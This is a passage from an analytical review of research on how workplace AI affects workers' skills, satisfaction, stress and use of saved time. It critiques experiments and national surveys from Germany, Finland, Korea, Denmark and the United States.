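Participants' goals may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly according to their results. Shen and Tamkin paid developers a flat fee and told them to work as fast as possible. Of the students who used AI, only 9% mainly had it do the work for them, and those students' advantage had faded a week later. This comparison includes only a few students, but it fits the pattern among the developers.

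People with little reason to learn often take the answer AI gives them. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) paid Americans recruited online a fixed amount to solve fraction problems, and gave a randomly chosen group an assistant based on GPT-5. After about ten minutes, they removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74%.

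Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass this check by copying the AI's answers, so it removed more weak solvers from the group without AI. In a second experiment, they tested everyone unaided at the start, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The remaining gap was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI.

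This result is a warning about motivation more than evidence of deskilling, because adults don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. The people who had used AI had practised less, and some had stopped trying. Those who had asked it for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 7% in the group without AI. People in Wu's experiments similarly reported boredom after they switched from ChatGPT to working alone.

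Studies of professionals and trainees are fewer, and their results differ. Contractor and Reyes report that, in a trial by David Autor and colleagues, senior patent lawyers did better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not. Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes training alongside the tool, which may account for some of the benefit. In customer support, by contrast, newcomers gained most while they had AI. Senior lawyers may learn more from a suggested draft because they can tell which parts are good.

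The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a University of Minnesota experiment in which law students who used AI early in a legal analysis did better later, even after the researchers took it away. The comparison group also used AI, but only to edit its final draft, according to Midwest Frontier AI's description of the design. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when to use AI than about whether to use it.

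In other cases, people neither gain nor lose skills. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which consultants without a technical background could do data science tasks with AI but not once it was gone. The study's researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. A consultant who stops using it is no less skilled than before, but an employer who mistakes what she can do with AI for her own skill may give her work she cannot check.

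Surveys are a poor substitute for such tests. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed knowledge workers, who reported putting less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI. The study did not test anyone's thinking, with or without AI, although news reports often treat it as evidence that AI weakens critical thinking. The caseworker could truthfully say that letters take her less thought with AI and still write an excellent one without it. Less effort could lead to a loss of skill if it meant less practice, or it could free her to think harder about something else.

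### Whether people still need the skill

The strongest reply to worries about deskilling is that people have always stopped practising things that machines do well, and have usually gained from it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published response to the Polish study. A doctor who can rely on AI to spot polyps might pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining, judging which growths matter and deciding what to do next. They compare this to using calculators and autopilots.

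Some programmers' accounts of their work support this view. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), many developers said AI let them take on work that had been impractical or beyond their reach. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) found that engineers now ask AI for information they used to look up in documentation, and suggested that even reading code is becoming less relevant. If so, some of the skills Shen and Tamkin tested may soon matter little.

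This is harmless only if the person and the AI together do at least as well as the person did before. The Polish figures don't clearly meet that condition, since doctors using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of procedures than they had without it a few months earlier. Workload may explain the drop, but the figures aren't evidence that the doctors' attention had moved somewhere more useful.

People must also be able to catch the AI's mistakes. Calculator users can safely forget how to do long division because a calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, but an AI assistant can write a fluent refusal letter that cites the wrong clause of a policy. A caseworker who uses one can safely get worse at polite phrasing, but she still needs to notice the wrong clause. If she learned the policies by writing the letters, just as the developers without AI seem to have learned to find errors by making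 them, it is hard to lose the first skill and keep the second.

Checking can also fail because people stop doing it thoroughly. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, links incomplete checking of AI code to a weaker understanding of it and less sense of ownership. It also found that shared team conventions gave developers another way to understand code, so they may not need to write every line to stay competent enough to supervise AI.

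The argument is weakest where someone has to take over at once. Van de Sande and colleagues offer the autopilot as a reassuring example, but the Polish team replied by citing research in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying skills. An autopilot may make most flights safer and still leave the pilot out of practice on the day it fails. Bainbridge made the same point about industrial plants. An office worker usually has more time. If the insurer's assistant fails for a week, delayed letters will annoy customers but harm few of them, and the caseworker can relearn as she goes.

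Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe if institutions do not preserve the abilities people need when AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which skills people need to keep. As AI makes fewer mistakes, that should be fewer skills, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, and people will have had less practice at spotting them.

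### How losing skill could affect wellbeing

A worker who loses a skill may lose confidence in her own judgement. Some evidence supports this, but it comes from what people say, not from tests of whether their skill has changed. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, most said that learning with AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. One expected never to be as good as "someone who grew up without artificial intelligence." Some developers in Shen and Tamkin's AI group said afterwards that they had felt lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

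Enjoyment and learning rose together among Contractor and Reyes's students, but people can also learn less without enjoying the work less. Both of Shen and Tamkin's groups reported high enjoyment, and the group with AI found the tasks easier. A satisfaction survey might therefore miss a loss of skill until the worker needed that skill.

The link between skill and autonomy is mostly an assumption, though a reasonable one. Karasek counted the use of skill as part of the latitude that protects people from strain. A caseworker who can no longer judge a draft letter may be allowed to overrule the AI but lack the skill to do so. She may then be answerable for a letter she doesn't really control. To test this, researchers would need to measure workers' unaided skill, sense of control and stress over the same period, which none of the colonoscopy studies or learning experiments did.

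How losing a skill affects a worker's employability depends on what employers will pay for. Losing a skill that AI can supply for every applicant may do her little harm, while losing the ability to catch AI's errors could make her easier to replace. Workers' fears of losing skill are real whether or not tests confirm them, but they are not evidence that employers value those workers less. Autor's registration for the patent-lawyer trial lists both skill acquisition and job satisfaction as outcomes, so the trial could show whether lawyers who learn more from AI are also happier in their jobs, but not what happens to their careers.

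## National surveys of satisfaction, stress and health

Experiments measure AI's effects on a few dozen or a few thousand people over hours or months. National surveys cover whole workforces, some for decades, and include direct questions about satisfaction, stress and health. But nobody assigns AI to respondents at random, so researchers have to build a fair comparison afterwards.

### Two decades of German data

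*Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025) used data from 2000 to 2020 from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same people every year. It found no sizeable average harm to the wellbeing or mental health of workers in occupations exposed to AI. These workers' physical health improved slightly, mainly among those without a college degree. The researchers suggest that the workers' jobs became less physically demanding, which would have little to do with AI office assistants.

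The method is an event study, a form of difference-in-differences that estimates the gap between two groups in each year before and after a change. Here the groups are workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and the change is the spread of AI through German firms from about 2015. Suppose insurance caseworkers rate their job satisfaction 7.3 out of 10 every year from 2011 to 2014, while bakers, whose work is less exposed, rate theirs 7.1. If both groups rate theirs 7.1 in 2019, the estimated effect of AI exposure is a loss of 0.2 points.

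The earlier years show whether the gap between more and less exposed workers was already changing. If it was 0.2 points in 2014 and already shrinking by 0.05 points a year, that trend would have closed it by 2018 without any AI. A steady gap in the earlier years makes that explanation less likely, but it can't rule out something else that began at the same time. For example, Germany introduced a national minimum wage in January 2015, which probably helped people in less exposed jobs most and could make exposed workers look worse off by comparison.

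The satisfaction results also changed between versions of the study. IZA's *How exposure to artificial intelligence affects worker well-being* (2023) summarises an earlier version, in which exposed workers became less satisfied with their jobs and lives after 2015 and more worried about job security. Both versions found no harm to mental health, so that result is more dependable than either satisfaction result.

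In the 2025 article, the researchers found no sizeable harm when they measured AI by occupational exposure, but they found small negative effects on job and life satisfaction when they used workers' own reports of AI in their jobs. Both results can be right. If AI lowered its users' satisfaction by 0.20 SD, and 25% of workers in exposed occupations used it compared with 5% elsewhere, the gap in average satisfaction between exposed and other occupations would change by only 0.04 SD, which a survey could easily miss.

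Workers' own reports of using AI avoid this dilution but are again open to selection bias. People who were already unhappy may have ended up in the jobs where employers introduced AI. Dissatisfied workers may also be more likely to notice it. Someone whose employer has imposed an unpopular system will remember it when an interviewer asks, while someone whose email program filters spam may not realise that she uses AI.

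The German data end two years before ChatGPT's release. According to *Digital Transformation and the Changing World of Work (DiWaBe 2.0)* (2025), more than half of German employees now use AI at work, most of them informally. Workers who choose to use a chatbot have more say over it than workers whose managers give them a system. Under Karasek's theory, it should also strain them less, so the older results may not apply to them.

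### Rising stress in Germany

Koch and Lodefalk (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Stress*, reached a more favourable conclusion from a different German survey. Interviewers spoke by telephone to about 20,000 workers in 2012 and a different 20,000 in 2018. Koch and Lodefalk scored 115 occupations separately for exposure to AI and to robots. Workers in more exposed occupations were less likely to report that their stress and work pressure had increased over the previous two years. The link with AI was stronger in 2018 and the link with robots was stronger in 2012, which roughly matches when each technology spread.

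This finding is narrower than "AI reduces stress". The question was about change in stress, so a nurse who had been under severe pressure for a decade would count as having no increase. In 2018, 42% of workers said their stress had risen, and only about 5% or 6% in either survey said it had fallen. Exposed workers therefore mostly avoided an increase in stress that others reported.

To test whether technology was responsible, Koch and Lodefalk separated workers whose firms had recently introduced new computer programs, machines or production processes from those whose firms had not. The link with stress appeared only in the first group, which makes it harder to argue that exposed occupations are simply calmer. However, a new computer program could be a payroll system without AI. Across all firms, workers in occupations more exposed to AI were also less likely to report rising stress in 2012,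 when few offices used AI, so some of the link probably reflects other features of these jobs. But among firms that had adopted new technology, the link was clear only in 2018, as would be expected if AI played a part.

The link appeared in manufacturing and the public sector but not in services, and more among engineers, clerks and labourers than among managers. Robots were associated with less stress mainly among people with 12 years of education or less, while the link with AI was similar for people with more and less education.

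Koch and Lodefalk also found the link only among people who often faced new tasks at work. They suggest that AI either creates more interesting tasks or helps people cope with unfamiliar ones. The comparison is weak because the estimates for AI were close, at −0.033 for people with new tasks and −0.025 for people without them. The second group was also only about a seventh as large, which may be why its result was not statistically significant. In the peer-reviewed 2025 version, they describe their evidence on stress as suggestive.

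### The Finnish disagreement

The most direct disagreement over AI and wellbeing comes from Finland. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) analysed the 2023 Quality of Work Life Survey, in which Statistics Finland questioned 5,742 employees, with a response rate of 71%. The survey asked about actual use of AI, including older tools such as machine translation and speech recognition as well as chatbots. Only 9% of employees worked with AI themselves, another 19% had colleagues who did, and 71% said their workplace had none.

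Bryson and colleagues first compared simple averages for AI users and other employees. They then adjusted for characteristics such as age, education, occupation, industry, remote work and health. As a further check, they also adjusted for people's opportunities to develop, relations with colleagues and support from supervisors. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations, for two comparisons. The first is between everyone who works with AI and people in workplaces without it. The second is between those who call AI an essential part of their work and everyone who does not use it.

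| Outcome and group | No adjustment | Adjusted for worker and job | Also adjusted for support and opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, all who work with AI | +0.16 | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Satisfaction, AI essential | +0.21 (not significant) | +0.16 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Engagement, all who work with AI | +0.25 | +0.12 | 0.00 (not significant) |
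| Engagement, AI essential | +0.46 | +0.36 | +0.19 |

AI users were more satisfied than other employees, but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers compared people in similar jobs. This is consistent with Jones's finding that AI users in the US already tended to hold better jobs. AI use was more strongly linked to engagement than to satisfaction, especially among people who relied on AI heavily.

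The last column is harder to interpret. Good employers may both support their staff and adopt AI early, in which case the adjustment rightly removes a benefit that AI did not cause. But AI may itself give people more chances to develop, and the adjustment would then remove part of its real effect. A single survey cannot separate these possibilities because it measures supervision, AI use and engagement at the same time.

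The finding of "no systematic link" does not rule out an effect. Among all those who work with AI, the 95% confidence interval for satisfaction runs from a fall of about 0.04 SD to a rise of 0.17 SD. This makes a large average loss of satisfaction unlikely but is consistent with a modest gain.

Dang and Huynh (2026) found in *AI and Stress* that Finnish workers who used AI were 4.4 percentage points more likely to report stress. This is a 25.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 17% to nearly 22%. AI users also did more unpaid work and were more absorbed in their work, but they were no more insecure about their jobs. The extra stress was mainly among men, union members, people who did not supervise others and staff of medium-sized workplaces.

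Their method is propensity score matching. Researchers use characteristics such as age, education and industry to estimate how likely each person is to use AI. They then match each user with a non-user who had a similar likelihood and compare their stress. For example, they might match the insurance caseworker, who uses AI and had an estimated 30% chance of doing so, with a bank clerk who had the same chance but doesn't use it. The comparison is fair only if the two don't differ in other ways that affect stress. If the caseworker turned to AI because she was already working unpaid in the evenings to clear a backlog, researchers would wrongly attribute her existing stress to AI.

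Dang and Huynh's abstract describes their data only as "rich survey data from Finland", so it is unclear whether the two studies used the same survey. Even if they did, both results can be true, because satisfaction, engagement and stress need not rise and fall together.

The two studies may have measured the same change under different names. One of the three statements in Bryson's engagement scale is "I feel happy when I am deep in my work", which is close to the absorption that Dang and Huynh associate with stress. A caseworker who gets so involved in difficult claims that she stays late without noticing would score as engaged in Bryson's study and as working more intensely in Dang and Huynh's. Unpaid work is easier to interpret because it means the job has spread into hours the employer does not pay for.

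Differences in method could also explain some of the disagreement. A yes-or-no measure of stress can show a change among a minority that an average would hide. If AI made four workers in a hundred stressed and the rest slightly happier, average satisfaction might not change. Bryson and colleagues also compared people with the same self-rated health. If AI made some users stressed enough to feel unwell, comparing them only with equally unwell non-users would understate the harm.

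The comparison group probably matters less. Bryson mainly compares AI users with employees in workplaces that have no AI, while a matching study might compare them with anyone who does not use AI, including users' colleagues. Adding those colleagues to Bryson's comparison group would lower the engagement gap for all users only from 0.12 to 0.11 SD. It would matter more if Dang and Huynh counted everyone in a workplace with AI as an adopter. In Bryson's survey, that would expand the adopter group from 9% to nearly 29% of employees, and most of that group would not use AI themselves.

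A more recent Finnish study, *Social comparison contributes to work exhaustion in the context of workplace AI use* (Savolainen, Osma and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 2,109 workers in autumn 2024 and again in spring and autumn 2025. The researchers separated differences between workers from changes within each worker, so someone who was always tired could not distort the results on change. Frequent AI use was not associated with exhaustion. Average exhaustion barely changed, from 14.9 to 14.5 on a scale from 0 to 30.

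Savolainen and colleagues found slightly more exhaustion with heavier AI use among people who often compare themselves with others. An example might be a caseworker who worries that a colleague gets more out of an AI assistant. But the result came from an exploratory analysis, and its confidence interval started at zero. People who felt competent with AI were less exhausted, although exhaustion may also make people feel less able to learn new software.

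This study measured exhaustion, not stress, so it does not contradict Dang and Huynh's. It is also limited, because its participants belonged to an online panel and those who dropped out had been somewhat more exhausted at the start. Tampere University's *AI transforms work in Finland*, which summarizes the wider project, adds that many employees see AI as a threat to their professional identity and find it demanding to learn new tools alongside their normal work.

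Finnish workers' own assessments are more positive. In December 2025, the trade union confederation SAK surveyed 1,812 members of its unions and found that a quarter used AI at work. These users reported good effects on stress and the pace of work more often than bad ones. They may have overrated the benefit, like the METR developers who misjudged their own speed.

### Fear and satisfaction in the Finnish data

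Bryson and colleagues also asked whether people thought technology might replace their work in the near future. In 2018, 7.9% thought so, compared with 7.8% in 2023, so the arrival of ChatGPT seems to have made little difference. The comparison is imperfect because interviewers asked the question in person in 2018, while employees answered it online in 2023, and people may answer differently without an interviewer present.

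Although the average was stable, workplaces differed widely. In 2023, 15.5% of those who worked with AI felt this threat, compared with 13.0% of those whose colleagues used it and 5.4% in workplaces without it. Some of that gap is due to the kinds of jobs in which people use AI. After adjustment, people who said it was somewhat true that AI was essential to their work were still 6.4 percentage points more likely to feel threatened than those who did not use AI. Dang and Huynh found no such effect on insecurity, perhaps because they asked a broader question or combined light and heavy users.

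Fear may help explain why AI users are no more satisfied on average. Users who saw no threat were about 0.1 SD more satisfied than unthreatened people in workplaces without AI, while users who felt threatened were about 0.24 SD less satisfied, so the two differences partly cancel out. However, people who felt threatened were less satisfied whether or not their workplace used AI, and unhappy employees may be more likely to feel threatened.

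The researchers used official records to follow the people surveyed in 2018. Those who had feared being replaced were no more likely than others to change occupation, return to education or lose their jobs between 2019 and 2023, apart from a difference in unemployment in 2020, during the pandemic. Only about 300 people had reported this fear, so a small increase in job loss would be difficult to detect. Their fears were also about the technology that existed in 2018.

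Bryson and colleagues suggest that Finland's strong unions, high trust and generous safety net may reduce both the benefits of AI and the fears about it. This is plausible, but a survey of one country cannot test it. Researchers would have to ask the same questions in a country where people who lose their jobs get less support.

### Employer reviews

Bryson and colleagues summarise three studies of reviews from Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. Two of them suggest that a moderate amount of AI is best for satisfaction. Chiong and Xie (2024) analysed millions of reviews posted after the launch of ChatGPT. Satisfaction, particularly with pay and changes to tasks, improved most in occupations with moderate exposure to AI and less where exposure was low or high. Schulz and colleagues (2025) compared firms and found that satisfaction was higher with moderate AI adoption and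 lower with intensive adoption, although firms that do a lot of research could adopt more AI before satisfaction fell. Chen and colleagues (2025) combined reviews with patents and job descriptions and found a generally positive link between AI and satisfaction.

A peak in the middle would make sense if firms gave AI the routine tasks first and the tasks that people value later. Losing the valued tasks would also give staff more reason to fear for their jobs.

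Employees choose whether to review their employer online, and those who do may differ from their colleagues. People with a grievance have a strong reason to post a review, and people looking for a new job are more likely to visit a review site. Suppose 60 of a firm's 100 employees are satisfied. If 6 of them and 8 of the 40 dissatisfied employees write reviews, 43% of the reviews are favourable. If the firm then introduces AI and worry leads the dissatisfied employees to post twice as many reviews, the favourable share falls to 27%, although nobody has become less satisfied.

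Bias in who writes reviews creates a false pattern when AI changes the mix of reviewers. If the same kinds of people always wrote reviews, the bias would largely cancel out when researchers compared one year with another. The mix is most likely to change in heavily exposed jobs, where news about automation gives people something to complain about, and this could produce the fall in satisfaction at high exposure.

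The reviews also do not show whether the writer uses AI, so researchers infer it from the occupation or the firm. Bryson and colleagues had Finnish data on individual use and found that satisfaction did not peak in the middle. After adjustment, it was highest among users at the two extremes, those who called AI essential and those who said it was not essential at all. These groups were small and the differences could be due to chance, so the Finnish figures do not rule out a peak in the middle. They also measure individual use, which can be low for many employees of a firm that relies heavily on AI.

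Broader definitions of AI can change the result again. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of over 8,000 employees in 27 European countries, found a small link between AI at work and lower financial security and life satisfaction. Its measure of AI included software that assigns tasks and tracks staff. Workers may welcome help with writing letters but resent a program that times their breaks, and averaging the two makes it hard to tell how either affects them.

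### Age, gender and education

Younger workers use AI more, but they do not clearly gain more from it. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed workers in seven of its members in early 2022. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Nakavachara, 2025) uses that survey to examine age and gender differences among 2,917 people in manufacturing and finance whose companies had adopted AI, 73% of whom used it themselves.

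AI users were 11 percentage points more likely than non-users to report that AI had improved mental health at work, 20 points more likely to report more enjoyment, and 8 points more likely to report better physical health and safety. But users rated how AI had changed their own wellbeing, while non-users rated how it had changed the wellbeing of workers in their company, so the gaps compare users' experience of AI with non-users' guesses about its effects.

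Nakavachara counted "don't know" together with "no effect" and "worsened", which could widen the gap because people are more likely to be unsure about their colleagues' mental health than about their own. If 55% of those with an opinion in each group believed AI had improved mental health, and a fifth of non-users but no users said they didn't know, the share would be 55% among users and 44% among non-users. That would produce an 11-point gap, as large as the real one, even though the two groups agreed.

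The table shows how many percentage points more often users than non-users reported an improvement in each generation.

| Generation | People (non-users) | Mental health | Enjoyment | Physical health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1997 or later | 348 (64) | −1 (not significant) | +15 | −1 (not significant) |
| Born 1981–1996 | 1,408 (305) | +17 | +22 | +13 |
| Born 1965–1980 | 952 (311) | +7 (not significant) | +21 | +4 (not significant) |
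| Born before 1965 | 209 (103) | +11 (not significant) | +11 (not significant) | +6 (not significant) |

Nakavachara concludes that people born between 1981 and 1996 benefit most, possibly because many are in mid-level jobs where AI can relieve them of routine work. Nakavachara also suggests that the youngest group gets less extra relief from AI because they grew up with digital technology. But the youngest group's results depend on only 64 non-users, and most of the differences between generations are small compared with their margins of error. The clearest difference is in mental health, between the youngest group and the one just above it in age.

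The evidence for a gender difference is even weaker. The gap between users and non-users in improved mental health was 11.9 points among women and 9.7 among men. Given the uncertainty in both figures, the true gap for women could be anywhere from roughly 8 points smaller to 13 points larger than the gap for men. Nakavachara's conclusion that women gain more in mental health is therefore not well supported. The conclusion that men gain more in physical health, based on gaps of 8.9 points for men and 7.0 for women, is not well supported either.

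Other studies find different age patterns. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Mental Health of Manufacturing Workers*, Wei and Li (2022) used 2018 survey data from China and found that AI improved mental health most among low-skilled workers and those born before 1980. AI was also associated with more overtime, but better working conditions seem to have mattered more. The effect of age probably depends on which tasks AI takes over. A machine that lifts heavy parts is most useful to someone whose back already hurts, while an assistant that drafts emails gives older workers no such advantage.

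Results also differ by education. The slight health improvement in the German panel was mainly among people without a college degree, who are more likely to do physical work. In the OECD survey, people with a degree were 8 to 13 points more likely to report improvements from AI. That figure combines users and non-users, so it shows that graduates view AI at work more favourably, but not that they benefit more from using it.

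### Heavy users, newer tools and people who have left

The people most likely to feel AI's effects are the hardest to study in a national survey because there are so few of them. Of the 5,742 employees in the Finnish survey, only 99 said it was completely true that AI was essential to their work. With a group that small, researchers can't distinguish a difference in satisfaction from chance unless it reaches about 0.2 standard deviations. Relying on AI all day could help or harm employees by less than that and still matter to them. To detect such an effect, survey organisations would need to deliberately recruit more heavy users.

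More people use AI now than when researchers collected much of this data. The German studies end in 2018 and 2020, the OECD interviews took place in early 2022, and the larger Finnish survey dates from the year after ChatGPT appeared. Savolainen's study, Gallup's panel of US employees and the Korean and Danish surveys of saved time are more recent.

Surveys of employees also miss people who have quit or lost their jobs, and AI could influence who leaves. For example, a department of 100 people might have an average stress score of 5.0. If the ten most stressed, who average 8.6, quit because they cannot stand a new AI system, the average among the other 90 is 4.6. A survey the following year would show lower average stress even if nobody who stayed felt any better.

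Koch and Lodefalk acknowledge that their survey covers only people in work, so it would not capture the stress of someone who lost their job to technology. Researchers using a panel such as Germany's can keep interviewing people after they leave work and record their health and life satisfaction, but they can't measure satisfaction with a job those people no longer have. Studies of current employees alone therefore risk finding an improvement because the workers AI harmed most have lost their jobs and dropped out of the sample.

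## What time-use surveys and payroll records show about saved time

The findings of three studies based on national data seem to differ on what workers do with the time AI saves. In Korea, workers appear to take much of it as breaks. In Denmark, workers expect to spend it on other tasks, and their pay and paid hours have hardly changed. In the United States, people in jobs exposed to AI seem to work longer than before.

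### More breaks in Korea

Suh and Oh of the Bank of Korea surveyed 5,512 workers online in May and June 2025. Just over half had used generative AI for work, and 37.4% had done so in the previous week. The researchers asked how many hours people spent at work each week and how many of those they worked, leaving out breaks and idle time. Respondents then chose their main tasks from a list for their occupation and said how AI had changed the time each task took. Among those who had used AI in the previous week, working time fell by an average of 3.8%. Across all workers, it fell by 1.4%.

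The savings were uneven. About half of users saved almost no time, while a small group saved more than 20%. Roughly 70% of a typical user's saving came from a single task. Data analysis and problem-solving took 11.8% less time with AI, and preparing educational materials took 9.8% less. A few tasks took longer, including handling customer complaints, the insurance caseworker's main job. An additional 20 years of experience was associated with 1.9 percentage points less time saved.

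Suh and Oh asked workers to rate their current output against a pre-AI level of 100, so an answer of 120 meant 20% more output. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, which indicates almost no linear relationship. Suh and Oh conclude that workers kept the gains mainly as leisure on the job.

The correlation alone cannot support that conclusion. It would also be close to zero if users produced 10% more on average regardless of how much time they saved. Someone who uses all her saved time to write more letters may also report higher output but no fall in her hours, so she would not count as having saved time. The output answers are also puzzling, because 36.1% of users said they now produced less. Two fifths of these people said they were not yet used to AI, but others may have misread the scale.

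Data on hours provide more direct evidence. Suppose the caseworker spends 40 hours a week at the office and works for 36 of them. If AI has cut her working time by 3.8%, it saves her about 1.4 hours a week. She now has 4 hours of breaks and idle time, compared with 2.6 without AI, so on-the-job leisure has risen by 3.4 percentage points, from 6.6% to 10% of her time at the office.

Suh and Oh report an increase of only 1.3 points among users. Some users may have gone home earlier or done other work with the rest of the time. The figure may instead cover all workers, whose average saving of 1.4% would produce an increase of about 1.3 points. The study seems to contain a similar mix-up elsewhere, because it puts the largest savings among users in any broad occupation at about 2.8%, which is impossible if the average user saved 3.8%.

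Nobody measured breaks before the workers had AI, so the increase depends on their own estimates of how AI changed their tasks. If the caseworker spends her saved hour on disputed claims but reports only that letters take less time, the calculation will count that hour as leisure.

Suh and Oh also asked people how AI had changed their job satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to +5. Among people with the same change in output, each extra percentage point of time saved was associated with a rating 0.039 points higher. Someone with the average saving would rate the change only about 0.15 points higher than someone who had saved no time, while someone who had saved 20% would rate it nearly 0.8 points higher. Producing 10% more was associated with a rating just 0.07 points higher.

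This pattern could arise because people enjoyed having more breaks, swapped dull tasks for better ones, or felt less rushed. Enthusiasm for AI could also produce it, because the same people estimated both the time saved and the effect on their satisfaction. METR's trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

### Other tasks and unchanged pay in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) combined workers' own reports with official records of their pay and hours. With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed people in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, such as office clerks, teachers, software developers and customer support staff. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, 22% of those invited, completed the survey in late 2024. To check whether respondents differed from people who didn't respond, the researchers randomly varied the prize for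 taking part. Larger prizes attracted more people but barely changed the answers, which makes serious bias from nonresponse less likely.

People who had used chatbots for work reported saving about 3% of their working hours, close to the Korean figure. The estimate is rough because respondents chose between broad ranges. For example, someone who used a chatbot once a week and saved between 15 minutes and an hour each time was counted as saving 37.5 minutes a week. The table shows the results for some occupations.

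| Occupation | Average time saved (% of working hours) | Users who saved any time | Users who reported higher job satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing professionals | 6.1 | 89.8% | 28.9% |
| Software developers | 5.6 | 83.8% | 30.5% |
| HR professionals | 3.5 | 84.4% | 25.3% |
| Customer support | 3.0 | 72.3% | 14.2% |
| Office clerks | 2.2 | 68.9% | 18.5% |
| Teachers | 0.7 | 63.7% | 13.2% |
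| All 11 occupations | 3.0 | 75.6% | 20.0% |

Satisfaction tended to be higher in occupations where workers saved more time, as the Korean results would suggest. But three quarters of users said they had saved time and only a fifth said they liked their job more, so saving time often did not make people like their job more. The question listed only benefits, so nobody could answer that chatbots had made the job worse.

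Attitudes to AI can also affect such answers. Users who said their employer encouraged chatbots were about 7 percentage points more likely to report higher satisfaction. When Humlum and Vestergaard used colleagues' reports of encouragement instead, the difference halved and could have been due to chance. People who like AI may be more likely both to notice encouragement and to report benefits.

The study's best-known result comes from asking people what they "expect to" do if AI saves time on a task. Among users who had saved any time, 85% chose "other tasks", 29% chose more of the same tasks, 7% chose breaks and 6% chose leisure. Humlum and Vestergaard describe this as workers reallocating their time, but the answers are closer to intentions than to a record of what happened. Respondents could also choose several options without saying how much time would go to each, and some may have been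 reluctant to admit that they would take longer breaks.

Chatbots also created work. The survey asked whether they had increased people's workload, either with more of the same tasks or with new kinds of task. About 8% of users reported new kinds of task where the employer had not encouraged chatbots, provided one or offered training, compared with about 17% where the employer had taken such steps. Those steps may have caused some of the new work, or employers may have taken them because the jobs were already changing.

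About 35% of the new tasks involving AI consisted of checking its output or making sure that people used it properly. About 26% involved fitting AI into existing routines, such as writing prompts or company rules. AI also created work for some people who had never used a chatbot at work. Among teachers who did not use one, 10% had extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with pupils who did. Comparing users with non-users would miss this, because AI adds to the workload of both groups. Respondents could not report a lighter workload, so the survey cannot show whether they had more or less to do overall.

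Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. They used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbots. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than these non-users, and other users about 4% more, but both gaps existed before ChatGPT. After its release, earnings and recorded hours changed no differently for users than for these non-users. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots daily, or who said they saved over an hour on each day of use, saw no detectable change in earnings.

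In a 40-hour week, 2% is 48 minutes and a 3% saving is 72 minutes. If users had cut their paid hours by all the time they saved, the records would probably show it, but they might not show a cut of half an hour. The records do make it unlikely that most users turned the saved time into higher pay, and only about 2% of users said that chatbots had affected their earnings at all.

Any benefit to these workers must therefore have come mostly in other forms. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that people may accept unchanged pay in exchange for easier or more engaging work, or may overestimate how much time they save. Payroll data can't show which explanation is right. A salaried caseworker's recorded hours can stay the same whether she takes longer breaks, works faster all day or finishes her files at home.

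The one change in the records was that chatbot users became more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, particularly IT support. The earnings of the users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish employees. AI may have helped them get better jobs by supplying knowledge they lacked. But people often change occupation for higher pay anyway, and newcomers to a job may have more need of a chatbot.

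The records also help show whether employers use the saved time to employ fewer young people. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell in several of the exposed occupations in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But the share of young workers did not fall faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. The largest extra fall that fits the data is a third of a percentage point. Since about 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, chatbot adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of an overall fall of about 0.6 points.

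This is good evidence that adopting firms did not cause most of the decline up to the end of 2024, but weaker evidence that AI played no part. Employers who had not yet adopted chatbots may have stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people, and the comparison would not detect that. Many people also used chatbots without their employer's encouragement, so the two groups of employers differed less in chatbot use than their labels suggest.

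### Longer hours in the United States

Jiang and colleagues used the American Time Use Survey, in which interviewers ask people everything they did the previous day. To study the effect of ChatGPT, they compared 8,148 diaries from 2022 and 2023, leaving out the technology sector. They ranked occupations from 1 to 100 by exposure to generative AI and tested whether working hours rose more in the more exposed ones. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with an increase of 3.75 hours of work a week after ChatGPT's release and a decrease of 3.85 hours of leisure. These are large changes, given that the average person in their data worked 35.2 hours.

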